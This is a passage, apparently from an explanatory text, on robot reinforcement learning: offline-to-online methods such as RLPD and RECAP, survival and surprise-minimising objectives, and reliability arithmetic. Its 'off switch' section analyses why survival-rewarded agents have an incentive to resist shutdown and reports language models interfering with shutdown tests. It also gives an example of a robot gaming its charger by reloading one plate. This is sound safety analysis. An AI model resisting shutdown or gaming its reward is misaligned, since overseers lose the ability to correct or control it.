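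Each of these methods has a setting, such as $c$, $\alpha$ or $\tau$, that somebody has to choose. In supervised learning, researchers set aside some of the labelled data and pick the setting that does best on it. As Levine acknowledges, offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent, because held-out recordings don't show what a different policy would have experienced. A robot maker may therefore have to test several settings on real robots, which brings back some of the failures that offline learning was supposed to avoid.

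### From recorded to live experience

A small amount of live practice can correct many wrong estimates. The grasping system QT-Opt succeeded on 87% of grasps after training only on 580,000 recorded attempts. Adding 28,000 live attempts raised its success rate to 96%, so about 5% more data removed more than two-thirds of the failures.

But performance can also drop when the robot switches from recorded data to live practice, and pessimism is one cause. Suppose the recorded way of loading a plate earns a return of 10, but CQL has lowered its estimated value to 2. In live practice, the robot tries a clumsier way that earns 4 and learns that value correctly. The clumsier way now looks twice as good as the recorded one, so the robot adopts it until further practice corrects the low estimate. Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents this by *calibrating* the values. It stops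 lowering an estimate once it reaches the return of a reference policy, usually the recorded behaviour. The recorded way then keeps a value of about 10, so the robot does not abandon it for the clumsier one.

Another cause is the sudden change in data. The network's estimates fit the recordings, but the live robot visits other states, and the first updates there can distort estimates that were useful elsewhere. WSRL, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), begins with a short warm-up phase that runs the trained policy unchanged to collect some data on the states it visits. Ordinary online learning then starts from the trained networks, without the old recordings.

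RLPD skips the offline phase and uses old data only during live practice. Half of every training batch comes from old data and half from the robot's new experience. Suppose the robot starts with 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each. After 100,000 live steps, these 2,000 steps make up only about 2% of all its experience. Random sampling would put about 5 of them in a batch of 256, but RLPD always includes 128. When the old dataset is huge, the fixed share also ensures that the first live experience is sampled often. RLPD also makes several updates for each step the robot takes, and it normalises the signals inside the value network to make these frequent updates safer.

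### Results on real robots

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used RLPD to train a robot arm with cameras, starting each task with 20 demonstrations. It compared the resulting policies with ones that imitated 100 expert demonstrations, testing each policy 100 times. The imitation figures in the table are approximate because they come from the reported ratios between the two success rates.

| Task | Training time | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
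|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a circuit-board component | 20 minutes | 100% | 10% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 31 minutes | 100% | 20% |
| Moving an object between bins | 105 minutes | 100% | 59% |

The third task took longer because forward-backward training required the robot to learn two policies. The trained policies also finished each task at least twice as fast as policies trained by imitation. Researchers at another laboratory set up the software for a different insertion task, and after 19 minutes of training the robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

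Each of these policies does one job, starting from an area 10 to 30 centimetres across. A policy that succeeds a hundred times in a row could also still have a true failure rate of 3%, which would mean three failures a day for the kitchen robot. Some of the system's prior knowledge is built into its engineering. The policy chooses a target ten times a second, while a separate controller running a thousand times a second limits how hard the arm can press, so that exploration doesn't damage the arm or the circuit board.

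HIL-SERL, a follow-up from the same year, let a person take over during practice when the robot was about to fail, and the robot learned from these corrections. It reached near-perfect success on a wider range of tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

RECAP, like FIND, starts from a vision-language-action model, but it updates the whole model instead of leaving it frozen. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, describe RECAP and tested it at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Their model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on various robots. For each new task, RECAP then works in rounds:

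1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts they take over to correct mistakes.
2. A value network learns from all the recordings to predict how many steps remain until success. It gives attempts that are heading for failure a very low value.
3. RECAP labels each action positive or negative, depending on how much it improved on the predicted outcome. Human corrections always count as positive.
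4. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In use, it always gets the positive label.

RECAP calculates how much an action improved the outcome, its *advantage*, over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and each step earns a reward of −1. Suppose the network first predicts 600 remaining steps, then predicts 500 after 50 steps. The advantage is $-50 - 500 + 600 = 50$, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. If it had dropped a box in that time and the prediction had risen to 800 steps, the advantage would have been −250.

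The value network learns from how recorded attempts ended and never searches for the highest value among untried actions, so it avoids the growing errors of the ten-action example. However, its predictions reflect a mixture of human operators and older policies, not the best policy the robot could follow.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with a version that learned the task from demonstrations alone. It also cut failures roughly in half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. When the robots folded only T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without human corrections increased successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. Two rounds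 of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

These are the company's own results, and people still labelled the attempts and reset the scene. Longer tasks need far more practice than SERL's. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or up to 160 hours of robot time. Successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so even a pretrained robot can get worse before it improves. To prevent drift, Amin and colleagues restarted training from the original pretrained model in every round, using all the data collected so far, which is closer to scheduled retraining than to continual learning.

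A group of robots can divide practice among them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine describes a flywheel in which robots become useful enough to deploy, and the experience they collect then makes them better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies learning across 96 robots. At a hundred grips a day each, that many robots would collect 600,000 grips in about two months, while one robot would need more than sixteen years. For comparison, the paper uses a modified version of RECAP with a separate value network for each task instead of a general one, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about the original.

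### Other sources of prior knowledge

Robot makers can also draw on experience that didn't come from a robot's own practice. The sources differ mainly in what they leave out.

| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Movements that work on the robot | Most mistakes, and ways to recover from them |
| Videos of people | Many tasks, objects and homes | The forces and joint movements a robot needs |
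| Simulators | Cheap practice and harmless failures | Anything the designers left out |
| Learned world models | Predictions that many tasks can share | Reliable predictions outside their data |
| Language models | General knowledge and plans | The details of one kitchen, and practice with physical contact |

Demonstrations are the most direct source of prior knowledge, but small errors add up over a long task. A robot that takes 200 seconds to make an espresso needs 10,000 movement commands at 50 a second. Even if it makes an unrecoverable error only once in 100,000 commands, it fails nearly 10% of the time. Skilled demonstrators make few errors, so they seldom show how to recover from them, which is one reason corrections during the robot's own attempts are so valuable.

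Robots can fail in a simulator any number of times without doing harm. But Levine told TechTalks that simulators are least useful where robots most need to learn, because the tasks at which people far outperform machines are also the hardest to simulate. For example, simulating other drivers realistically requires solving much of the driving problem first. His argument is stronger for kitchen tasks than for walking, where training in simulation has worked well.

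A learned world model uses real data to learn to make predictions. Once the model can predict how a plate moves, the robot can use it to load the dishwasher or set the table, since the physics is the same. In his slides, Levine recommends such models when the robot has only a few hours of experience or many different tasks, but warns that they typically lead to worse final performance than learning values directly. Planning with a world model carries the same risk as the ten untried actions, because a search for the best predicted outcome tends to select plans that the model wrongly predicts will go well.

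These sources work best together. RECAP's model starts from a network trained on web images and text, then learns from demonstrations and finally from the robot's own practice. Zhang and Anwar, in *From Generalists to Specialists*, likewise argue that general models need experience from the robot's actual surroundings. They describe a system that learns a reward function from five demonstrations per task and a larger collection of robot data. They report that an hour of live practice then improved its policies fivefold, but this ratio doesn't show how reliable the policies became.

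### Outdated data, missing failures and untried alternatives

Old data can make an agent confident in an action that no longer works, and the count penalty doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the amount of data. Suppose the kitchen robot has 10,000 recordings of pulling open a dishwasher latch, with a success rate of 95%. The family then buys a dishwasher whose latch must be pressed. The robot has only 20 recordings of pressing, also with a 95% success rate. With $c = 1$, pulling gets a score of $0.95 - 0.01 = 0.94$ and pressing gets $0.95 - 0.22 = 0.73$. If the robot always chooses the higher score and averages all its data, it will pull the new latch about 2,900 times without success before it tries pressing.

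Methods that keep mixing in old data have a similar problem, since half of each RLPD batch may show the old latch. WSRL drops the old recordings once live practice begins, but its networks still start with the old values. The robot could keep what the old recordings show about plates by recording which dishwasher it was using, but only if somebody realised in advance that this would matter.

Past data that lacks failures is a problem because a learner needs examples of failure to recognise one. Zhang and Anwar report that reward models trained only on successful demonstrations can't properly judge a failing robot. Their system creates artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards, so that a hand approaching a cup appears to move away from it. This teaches the reward model what losing progress looks like, but a reversed video of a successful grip doesn't show a glass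 shattering. RECAP gets real failures from the robot's own attempts. For accidents too dangerous to repeat, such as a fire, a robot maker has to rely on simulation, written rules or other people's records.

Prior knowledge can also discourage exploration. A common way to improve a policy while keeping it close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

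where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. An action with probability zero under the reference policy stays at zero, however good it is. Suppose the family's dishwasher opens by itself when someone taps the door, and the pretrained robot taps it once in a million openings. If tapping has an advantage of 1 over pulling and $\beta = 0.1$, one round of improvement raises its probability to about 2%. But the robot first has to find out that tapping works, and at ten openings a day it would try this on average once in 274 years.

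Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP's exploration is "largely greedy", since it relies on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. *ExToken* (2026) proposes a more structured way for pretrained robot models to explore. More random movement would help the kitchen robot discover how the dishwasher opens, but it would also lead the robot to break glasses, which its prior knowledge was meant to prevent. A single demonstration by the family would be a much faster and safer way to teach an action as unlikely as tapping the door.

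## Survival as a goal

A robot that tries out new movements can break itself as well as objects around it, and a broken robot stops earning reward and stops learning. This makes survival an attractive goal to give an agent. Staying in working order requires many useful habits, and designers would not have to write a separate reward for each one.

### Four roles for survival

Survival can play several roles in training, and the role affects what the agent learns.

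| Role of survival | What training aims for | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reward | As many steps in operation as possible | The robot earns a point for every step it still works |
| A constraint | The most task reward within a limit on risk | The robot cleans as fast as it can without exceeding a set risk of a fall |
| Regulation | Internal variables close to their ideal values | The robot keeps its battery charged and its motors cool |
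| A by-product | Something else | The robot copies recordings that contain no accidents, and so has few itself |

Benchmarks often mix these roles. The hopper, for example, earns points both for staying upright and for speed.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) uses "survival" in an unrelated sense, taken from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen. Here the event is reaching a goal, so a high "survival probability" means that the agent has probably not reached it yet. An earlier version of the method produced simulated humanoids that lunged at the target and fell over, so the new version trains the agent to stay at the target for several steps in a row.

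### One point for every step

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it is in operation and has a constant risk $p$ of destruction per step. Its value is the point for the present step plus, if it survives, the discounted value of being in the same position one step later:

$$V = 1 + \gamma(1-p)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}$$

| Risk per step | Average life in steps | Value with $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value with $\gamma = 0.9999$ |
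|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Endless | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 99 |

At ten steps a second, the kitchen robot lasts 100 seconds on average if its risk of being destroyed is 0.001 per step. Yet with $\gamma = 0.99$, its value is still 91% of an indestructible robot's, because the discount has the same effect as a 1% chance that everything ends at each step, and an extra 0.1% makes little difference. Suppose a risk-free way of working has a value of 100, and a reckless way with this 0.1% risk earns 10% more reward per step. The reckless way's value would be $1.1 \times 91 \approx 100.1$, so the agent would do slightly better by choosing it.

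The sign of the other rewards matters too. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it finishes a task. If it has no chance of finishing, carrying on is worth −100, while destroying itself stops the losses. A large enough penalty for failure, like the one in RECAP, removes the incentive to self-destruct.

When survival is part of the reward, the agent can trade it against the task, so for a dishwashing robot, enough clean plates can always justify a higher risk of destruction. A survival constraint instead limits the agent to policies whose risk stays below a set level, and the agent maximises its task reward among those. No amount of reward then justifies exceeding the limit. Someone still has to choose that limit, and the agent has to estimate its risk of destruction without being destroyed in the process.

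### Keeping the body in balance

A point per step gives no warning, because it stops only when the agent is already destroyed. Animals get earlier signals, such as hunger and cold. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a theory of how animals might learn from such signals. They describe the body by a list of variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value called its *setpoint*. The *drive* measures how far the current state $H$ is from the setpoint $H^*$:

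$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

If $m$ and $n$ are both 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. When an outcome changes the state from $H$ to $H + K$, the reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ to match the behaviour of animals. Suppose the kitchen robot's only variable is its battery charge, with a setpoint of 80%. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the deviation. Charging from 30% to 40% then earns $50^2 - 40^2 = 900$ points, and charging from 60% to 70% earns 300. Charging from 80% to 90% loses 100 points.

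The same formula makes the robot cautious. At 30% charge, a certain gain of 10 percentage points brings a reward of 900, while a coin toss between 20 points and nothing brings 800 on average. Needs also compete, in that one unmet need can reduce the reward for meeting another. If the battery is 40 points below its setpoint, charging it to the setpoint brings a reward of 1,600. If the motors are also 30 degrees too hot, the same charge brings only about 936. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the approach, reports that experiments have found such competition between needs in animals.

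Adding up the discounted rewards shows what such an agent learns to do:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, the agent gets the most reward by keeping future deviations small. Without discounting, only the first and last states affect the total reward. A robot could let its motors overheat and then cool them, and the reward for cooling would cancel the penalty for overheating. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards to keep its body stable. This follows only because they reward *changes* in the drive. With a reward of $-D$ at every step, overheating would lower the robot's total reward even without discounting.

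Such an agent can also act before anything goes wrong. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without any alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response from the reward formula. A kitchen robot could similarly learn to charge before the family's dinner instead of waiting for a low battery.

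Yoshida and colleagues describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to fetch food. The review also cites work by Yoshida and others that applied the method to real robots. For a robot, however, designers have to choose the variables, their setpoints and a common scale for degrees and percentages. These variables cover only some of the ways a robot can fail, since one with a full battery and cool motors can still fall down the stairs.

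An agent's internal variables also affect its ability to regulate them, an effect that *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls "vulnerability". If the robot has 3% charge left and needs 5% to reach the charger, it can't recover by itself, even though its battery isn't empty.

### Minimising surprise

Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive can also be understood as *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the body in its present state. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, build a reward on the same idea. Their method needs no setpoints, because the agent's own experience determines which states count as normal. An episode works like this:

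1. The agent starts with an almost empty statistical model of the states it has visited, $p_\theta(s)$. In a simple case, the parameters $\theta$ are the mean and spread of each observed quantity.
2. The policy chooses an action. Its inputs are the current state, the model's parameters and the number of states visited so far.
3. The environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent's reward is $\log p_\theta(s')$, so familiar states earn more.
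4. The algorithm adds the new state to the model, which changes the reward for every later state.
5. After a number of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as DQN improves the policy.

If the model is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward for one quantity is, apart from a constant,

$$-\log \sigma - \frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

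Suppose the quantity is room temperature, with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The agent receives a reward of −0.7 for a reading of 20 and −5.2 for a reading of 26. If the agent steadies the temperature enough that the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the reward for a reading of 20 rises to +0.7. The agent therefore benefits from making its world more regular as well as from staying near the average.

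The policy needs the model as an input because the same state earns different rewards as the model changes. Without this input, the rewards would appear to drift for no reason, just as the garden path's success rate would to a robot that can't observe the season.

In Tetris, a growing pile keeps producing boards the agent hasn't seen before, while clearing rows brings back familiar, nearly empty ones. The SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly without receiving any game reward. By the end of training it had stopped losing, as had a comparison agent that received −1 for each loss. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents rewarded for novelty instead built ever stranger piles in Tetris, and their humanoids jumped off the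 cliff.

With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't walk well on a treadmill, but adding a novelty bonus improved its walking. The two rewards don't just cancel out, because the novelty bonus compares a state with all past training, while SMiRL compares it with the current episode. In a game where enemies chase the agent, the doors to a safe room change position in each episode. Under the best policy, the agent accepts more surprise while it looks for the doors so that it can reach the quiet room. The agent needed an exploration bonus to discover this policy.

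### What makes an environment unstable

Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to work in *unstable* environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. To measure instability, they compare the entropy, or variety, of the states visited by a random policy, a novelty-seeking policy and SMiRL. The score in the table's last column is the sum of the first two differences, and a negative score indicates an unstable environment.

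| Game | Novelty-seeking minus random | SMiRL minus random | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play already produces about as much variety as deliberately seeking it, but keeping order takes skill. In Berzerk, a random player already sees little variety, and reaching new states takes skill. The score also depends on how well the algorithms learned. In River Raid, SMiRL visited more varied states than a random policy, which suggests that it failed at its own objective, so the score may be a poor measure of the game.

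These tests also differ from a year in a kitchen because SMiRL's model starts afresh in each episode. Berseth and colleagues leave learning without episodes to future research. If the kitchen robot never reset its model, the model would adapt as slowly as a running average, and the family's new dishwasher would remain surprising for months.

### The dark room

The *dark-room objection* is that an agent which minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Suppose the kitchen robot sees 100 equally common views on an ordinary day, so its reward for each is $\log(1/100) \approx -4.6$. If tidying reduces this to 10 equally common views, the reward for each rises to about −2.3. But the robot can get the maximum reward of 0 without tidying, by facing a blank wall so that it sees only one view.

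Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that SMiRL may find trivial solutions in a static world, but argue that realistic worlds keep disturbing the agent. Tetris pieces keep falling, and an animal in a dark room gets hungry. The argument holds when disturbances reach the agent and it can prevent them only by doing something useful. It is weaker when the agent can escape them. In the paper's illustration, a robot protects itself from changing weather by building a shelter. Building it takes impressive skill, but the finished shelter is very like a dark room.

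Defenders of surprise-minimising theories of the brain add that animals start with expectations, so an animal that expects food and company would find an empty room surprising. Designers using SMiRL can similarly fill the model with chosen states before the agent starts. In one experiment, starting the model with eight recordings of walking helped a humanoid learn to walk with fewer falls. If the kitchen robot's model started with recordings of clean counters, dirty ones would count as surprising. This answers the objection, but only because a person has specified the task.

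The outcome also depends on what the agent can sense. If the robot's observations include its battery level, facing a blank wall becomes more surprising as the battery runs down. Facing a wall is again the least surprising option once the robot finds a blank one next to the charger.

### Survival without a survival reward

Agents can also learn to survive when nothing in their reward encourages it. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents on recorded data after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In all, they trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including CQL and implicit Q-learning.

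The table shows how many steps the hopper stayed up, out of a maximum of 1,000, after training with ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms.

| Source of the recordings | In the recordings | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| One policy of medium skill | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Many policies | 197 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

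With the reversed reward, the hopper loses points for standing and for moving forward, yet in the first two rows it stayed up for almost the whole episode. Agents trained with wrong rewards on the recordings from one medium-skilled policy also generally scored well on the actual task.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the necessary combination of pessimism about unfamiliar actions and a one-sided dataset. Recordings end early if the hopper falls and continue if it stays up, so a policy can remain among recorded situations for a long time only by keeping the hopper upright.

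Suppose the reversed reward is −1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying up forever is worth −100, so an ordinary agent would fall at once. But a pessimistic agent may value an unrecorded situation at −200, the lowest estimate that ATAC's settings allow in this case. Staying up is then the better choice, however unpleasant the reward makes it. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

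$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c} \leq 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $c$ is a cost of 1 for every situation and action outside the data support. "Survival" here means staying within the data, which is the same as staying upright only if the data are right for it. For the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the moments at which the hopper fell. Otherwise, lying on the floor would have counted as a recorded, permanent state, and an agent could have "survived" by falling.

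Removing the falls also makes the first row of the table look more paradoxical than it is. When the researchers removed them but kept the true reward, ATAC's average rose from 79 to 567 steps, so the edited data probably explains much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards. The researchers also tuned the level of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, using scores on the real task. Someone without a correct reward couldn't tune it this way.

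### Where the instinct fails

The data for the two-legged halfcheetah is not one-sided, because its episodes never end early. Recordings of bad runs are as long as recordings of good ones, so staying within the data does not favor good behavior. On a scale from roughly 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, CQL trained on recordings of random movement scored 30.7 with the true reward, but 1.0 with all rewards set to zero, −1.4 with random rewards and −5.4 with reversed ones. Wrong rewards worked on recordings from an expert, because everything in those was worth copying.

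Diverse data weaken the effect too. The recordings in the last row of the hopper table come from many policies, so they contain many ways of staying up. Agents with wrong rewards stayed up far longer than the recorded hoppers, but generally scored lower on the task than agents with the true reward. More varied data, which usually help an offline learner, can therefore hurt one whose reward is wrong.

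The algorithm matters as well. On recordings of another two-legged figure, the walker, CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely.

If people always step in before an accident while the kitchen robot is collecting data, a pessimistic learner gets a reason to avoid accidents without ever seeing one. Li and colleagues tested a version of this by deleting every step that broke a safety rule from 16 simulated safety datasets, then training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These did about as well as specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved driving in circles, where the agents broke the rules far too often.

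But their guarantee requires that some good policy stays within the data. If the dog trips the robot in a way that no recording covers, pessimism makes every action look bad and doesn't help the robot choose. A bias in the data is also hard to correct later. If the recorded operators always neglected one corner of the kitchen, changing the reward may not make the robot clean it.

### A parked robot survives

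If survival is the whole reward, the kitchen robot's best plan may be to sit in its charger. With $\gamma = 0.99$, parking safely is worth 100 and working at a risk of 0.001 per step is worth 91. Suppose that working earns an additional reward of $w$ per step. Working is then the better choice only if

$$w > \frac{\gamma p}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $w$ has to exceed only 0.1, but with $\gamma = 0.9999$ it has to exceed 10, so each step of work must be worth more than ten times as much as a step of survival. A longer horizon makes the agent give more weight to risks, but it also makes doing nothing more attractive.

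Animals can't survive by staying still, because they have to find food. Robot makers could imitate this by letting the robot charge only after it has worked. Its survival would then depend on how the charger detects work. If the charger turned on after 50 plates had gone into the dishwasher, the robot could load the same clean plate 50 times. The maker would still have to define good work, which a survival reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

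Combining a survival objective with a task reward is more practical, but the results depend heavily on how the two are weighted. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) added SMiRL's reward to the task reward of an agent that sets electricity prices in a simulated office. With a weight of 0.12 on SMiRL's reward, the agent reached the same final reward as without it, in about half as many steps. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference, and weights of 0.25 or more gave worse results than leaving SMiRL out.

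Even at the best weight, the prices pushed the workers' electricity use into a large peak just before the expensive hours. Consumption was predictable from day to day and cheap for the building, but neither reward accounted for effects on the grid. The researchers admit that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same.

### The off switch

An agent rewarded for staying in operation also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. If its owner switches it off for good with probability $q$ per step, this affects $V$ in the same way as a risk of destruction. With $q = 0.001$ and no other risk, preventing the shutdown raises $V$ from 91 to 100.

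An agent can have a reason to stay on without a survival reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. But the robot no longer has this reason once it delivers the coffee, whereas an agent rewarded for every step of operation always has a reason to stay on.

The argument establishes an incentive, but a trained agent won't necessarily act on it. The agent needs some way to affect the switch, and it needs to have learned that using it increases its reward. The hopper meets neither condition. This is less reassuring for systems whose broad prior knowledge may include information about off switches from the start. In recent tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although researchers disagree about whether this reflects a drive to survive, persistence with the task or the wording of the tests.

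Designers can try to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. If the learning algorithm treats a shutdown as a truncation, like the hopper's time limit, it still counts the reward that would have followed, so a shutdown doesn't lower the agent's estimated return. But the agent also has no incentive to keep the switch working, and someone has to make sure that every shutdown is recorded as a truncation. Designers can instead compensate the agent for the reward it loses, but they have to set the right amount. If its future is worth 91 points and it receives 95 for a shutdown, the agent gains by provoking its owner into pressing the switch.

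Another reply is that an agent uncertain about what people want should value its off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan for the kitchen has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the family and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless is worth 2 on average. If the owner can tell which it is and stops only a bad plan, leaving the switch alone is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the owner judges wrongly 30% of the time, it is worth 3, which is still better than going ahead regardless. The advantage disappears if the owner is wrong 40% of the time, or if the robot is certain that its plan is good.

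This reply works only if the robot's goal is the family's benefit. A robot whose goal is to stay on has nothing to learn from the owner's decision, because shutdown ends its reward whether or not the owner has a good reason.

A short horizon also weakens the incentive to block a shutdown. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, blocking a shutdown due in one minute is worth about 0.24 points out of 100. But the same short horizon makes the robot neglect a motor that will burn out later in the year. Extending the horizon to a year would give it a reason to look after the motor and, if it is rewarded for staying on, a reason to stop its owner from switching it off.

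Designers can separate avoiding damage from avoiding shutdown by rewarding the robot for its work and placing a limit on damage, instead of rewarding time in operation. A robot that is switched off doesn't wear out its motors or fall down the stairs, so shutdown satisfies the limit. The robot may still have a reason to resist shutdown in order to finish its work, but the limit on damage doesn't give it another.

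## Robustness and reliability over a long period of operation

A limit on damage helps only if the robot stays within it for months as the kitchen changes. Staying within it for the first week is weak evidence that the robot will continue to do so.

### Robust, reliable, adaptable, safe

A robot can have one of the following properties and lack another. *Robustness* means maintaining performance when conditions differ from those in training. *Reliability*, in the engineering sense, is the probability of operating without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Adaptability* is how quickly a system regains its performance by learning after a change. *Safety* concerns the harm a system does, whether or not it finishes its work.

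| The kitchen robot | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Works equally well with any dishwasher, but its control program crashes at random about once a week | Robustness | Reliability |
| Has loaded one dishwasher for five years without a fault, but fails with every other model | Reliability | Robustness |
| Fails with a new latch, then masters it in 20 tries | Adaptability | Robustness |
| Freezes several times a day, but never breaks anything | Safety | Reliability |
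| Finishes every job, but leaves knives where a toddler can reach them | Reliability | Safety |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, dividing it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its score for consistent outcomes is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, although its reliability in the engineering sense is zero.

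*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing \$10,000 and otherwise costs \$1, the average cost is about \$11, of which \$10 comes from the rare expensive failures. Someone who studied 1,000 failures would still have a 37% chance of never seeing an expensive one.

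Any figure for reliability therefore depends on what counts as a failure. The calculations below are about final failures, which end the system's working life. For a robot, this might be a fall down the stairs. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an app that sends people prompts about their health. If a user finds the prompts annoying and deletes the app, it can no longer send that person prompts.

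### The arithmetic of lasting a year

If the chance of final failure is $p$ in every hour, whatever happened before, the chance of lasting $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = (1-p)^t \approx e^{-pt}$$

| Risk per hour | Chance of lasting 1,000 hours | Chance of lasting a year | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.016% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 42% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 92% | 300,000 |
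| 1.15 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 2,600,000 |

If a robot has a 0.1% risk of failing each hour, its chance of surviving a year of continuous operation is only about one in 6,400. For a 99% chance of lasting the year, the failure rate has to be $-\ln(0.99)/8{,}760$ per hour, or about 1.15 failures per million hours.

The last column uses the *rule of three*, the general form of the earlier calculation for broken glasses. After $n$ hours without a failure, a system's makers can be 95% confident that its risk per hour is below about $3/n$ (since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). Showing a 99% chance of lasting a year therefore takes about 2.6 million failure-free hours, which would take one robot 300 years or 1,000 robots 109 days. If a single robot fails during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.1 million hours.

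By the same rule, a robot arm that succeeds in all 100 test episodes, as SERL's did, could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

Aviation has far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate by testing alone. Engineers avoid needing that much testing partly through redundancy. If two independent systems each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in ten billion. But two copies of one neural network are not independent, since an image that confuses one will confuse the other.

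### When the risk isn't constant

All of this assumes that every hour carries the same risk and that failures are independent, which is sometimes a fair approximation. In the six-hour run of the robot arm FIND, a person had to step in 30 times. If those interventions had been scattered at random, the longest gap would have been about 47 minutes on average, and the actual longest gap was 48 minutes. But this is only one run, and none of the failures was final.

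The assumption can make the forecast too pessimistic. Suppose one new robot in ten has a loose cable and a 1% risk of failing per hour, while the other nine never fail. The average risk among new robots is 0.1% per hour, as in the first row of the table, but 90% of them last 1,000 hours, not the forecast 37%. Manufacturers can find the faulty robots by running new ones for a few weeks before selling them.

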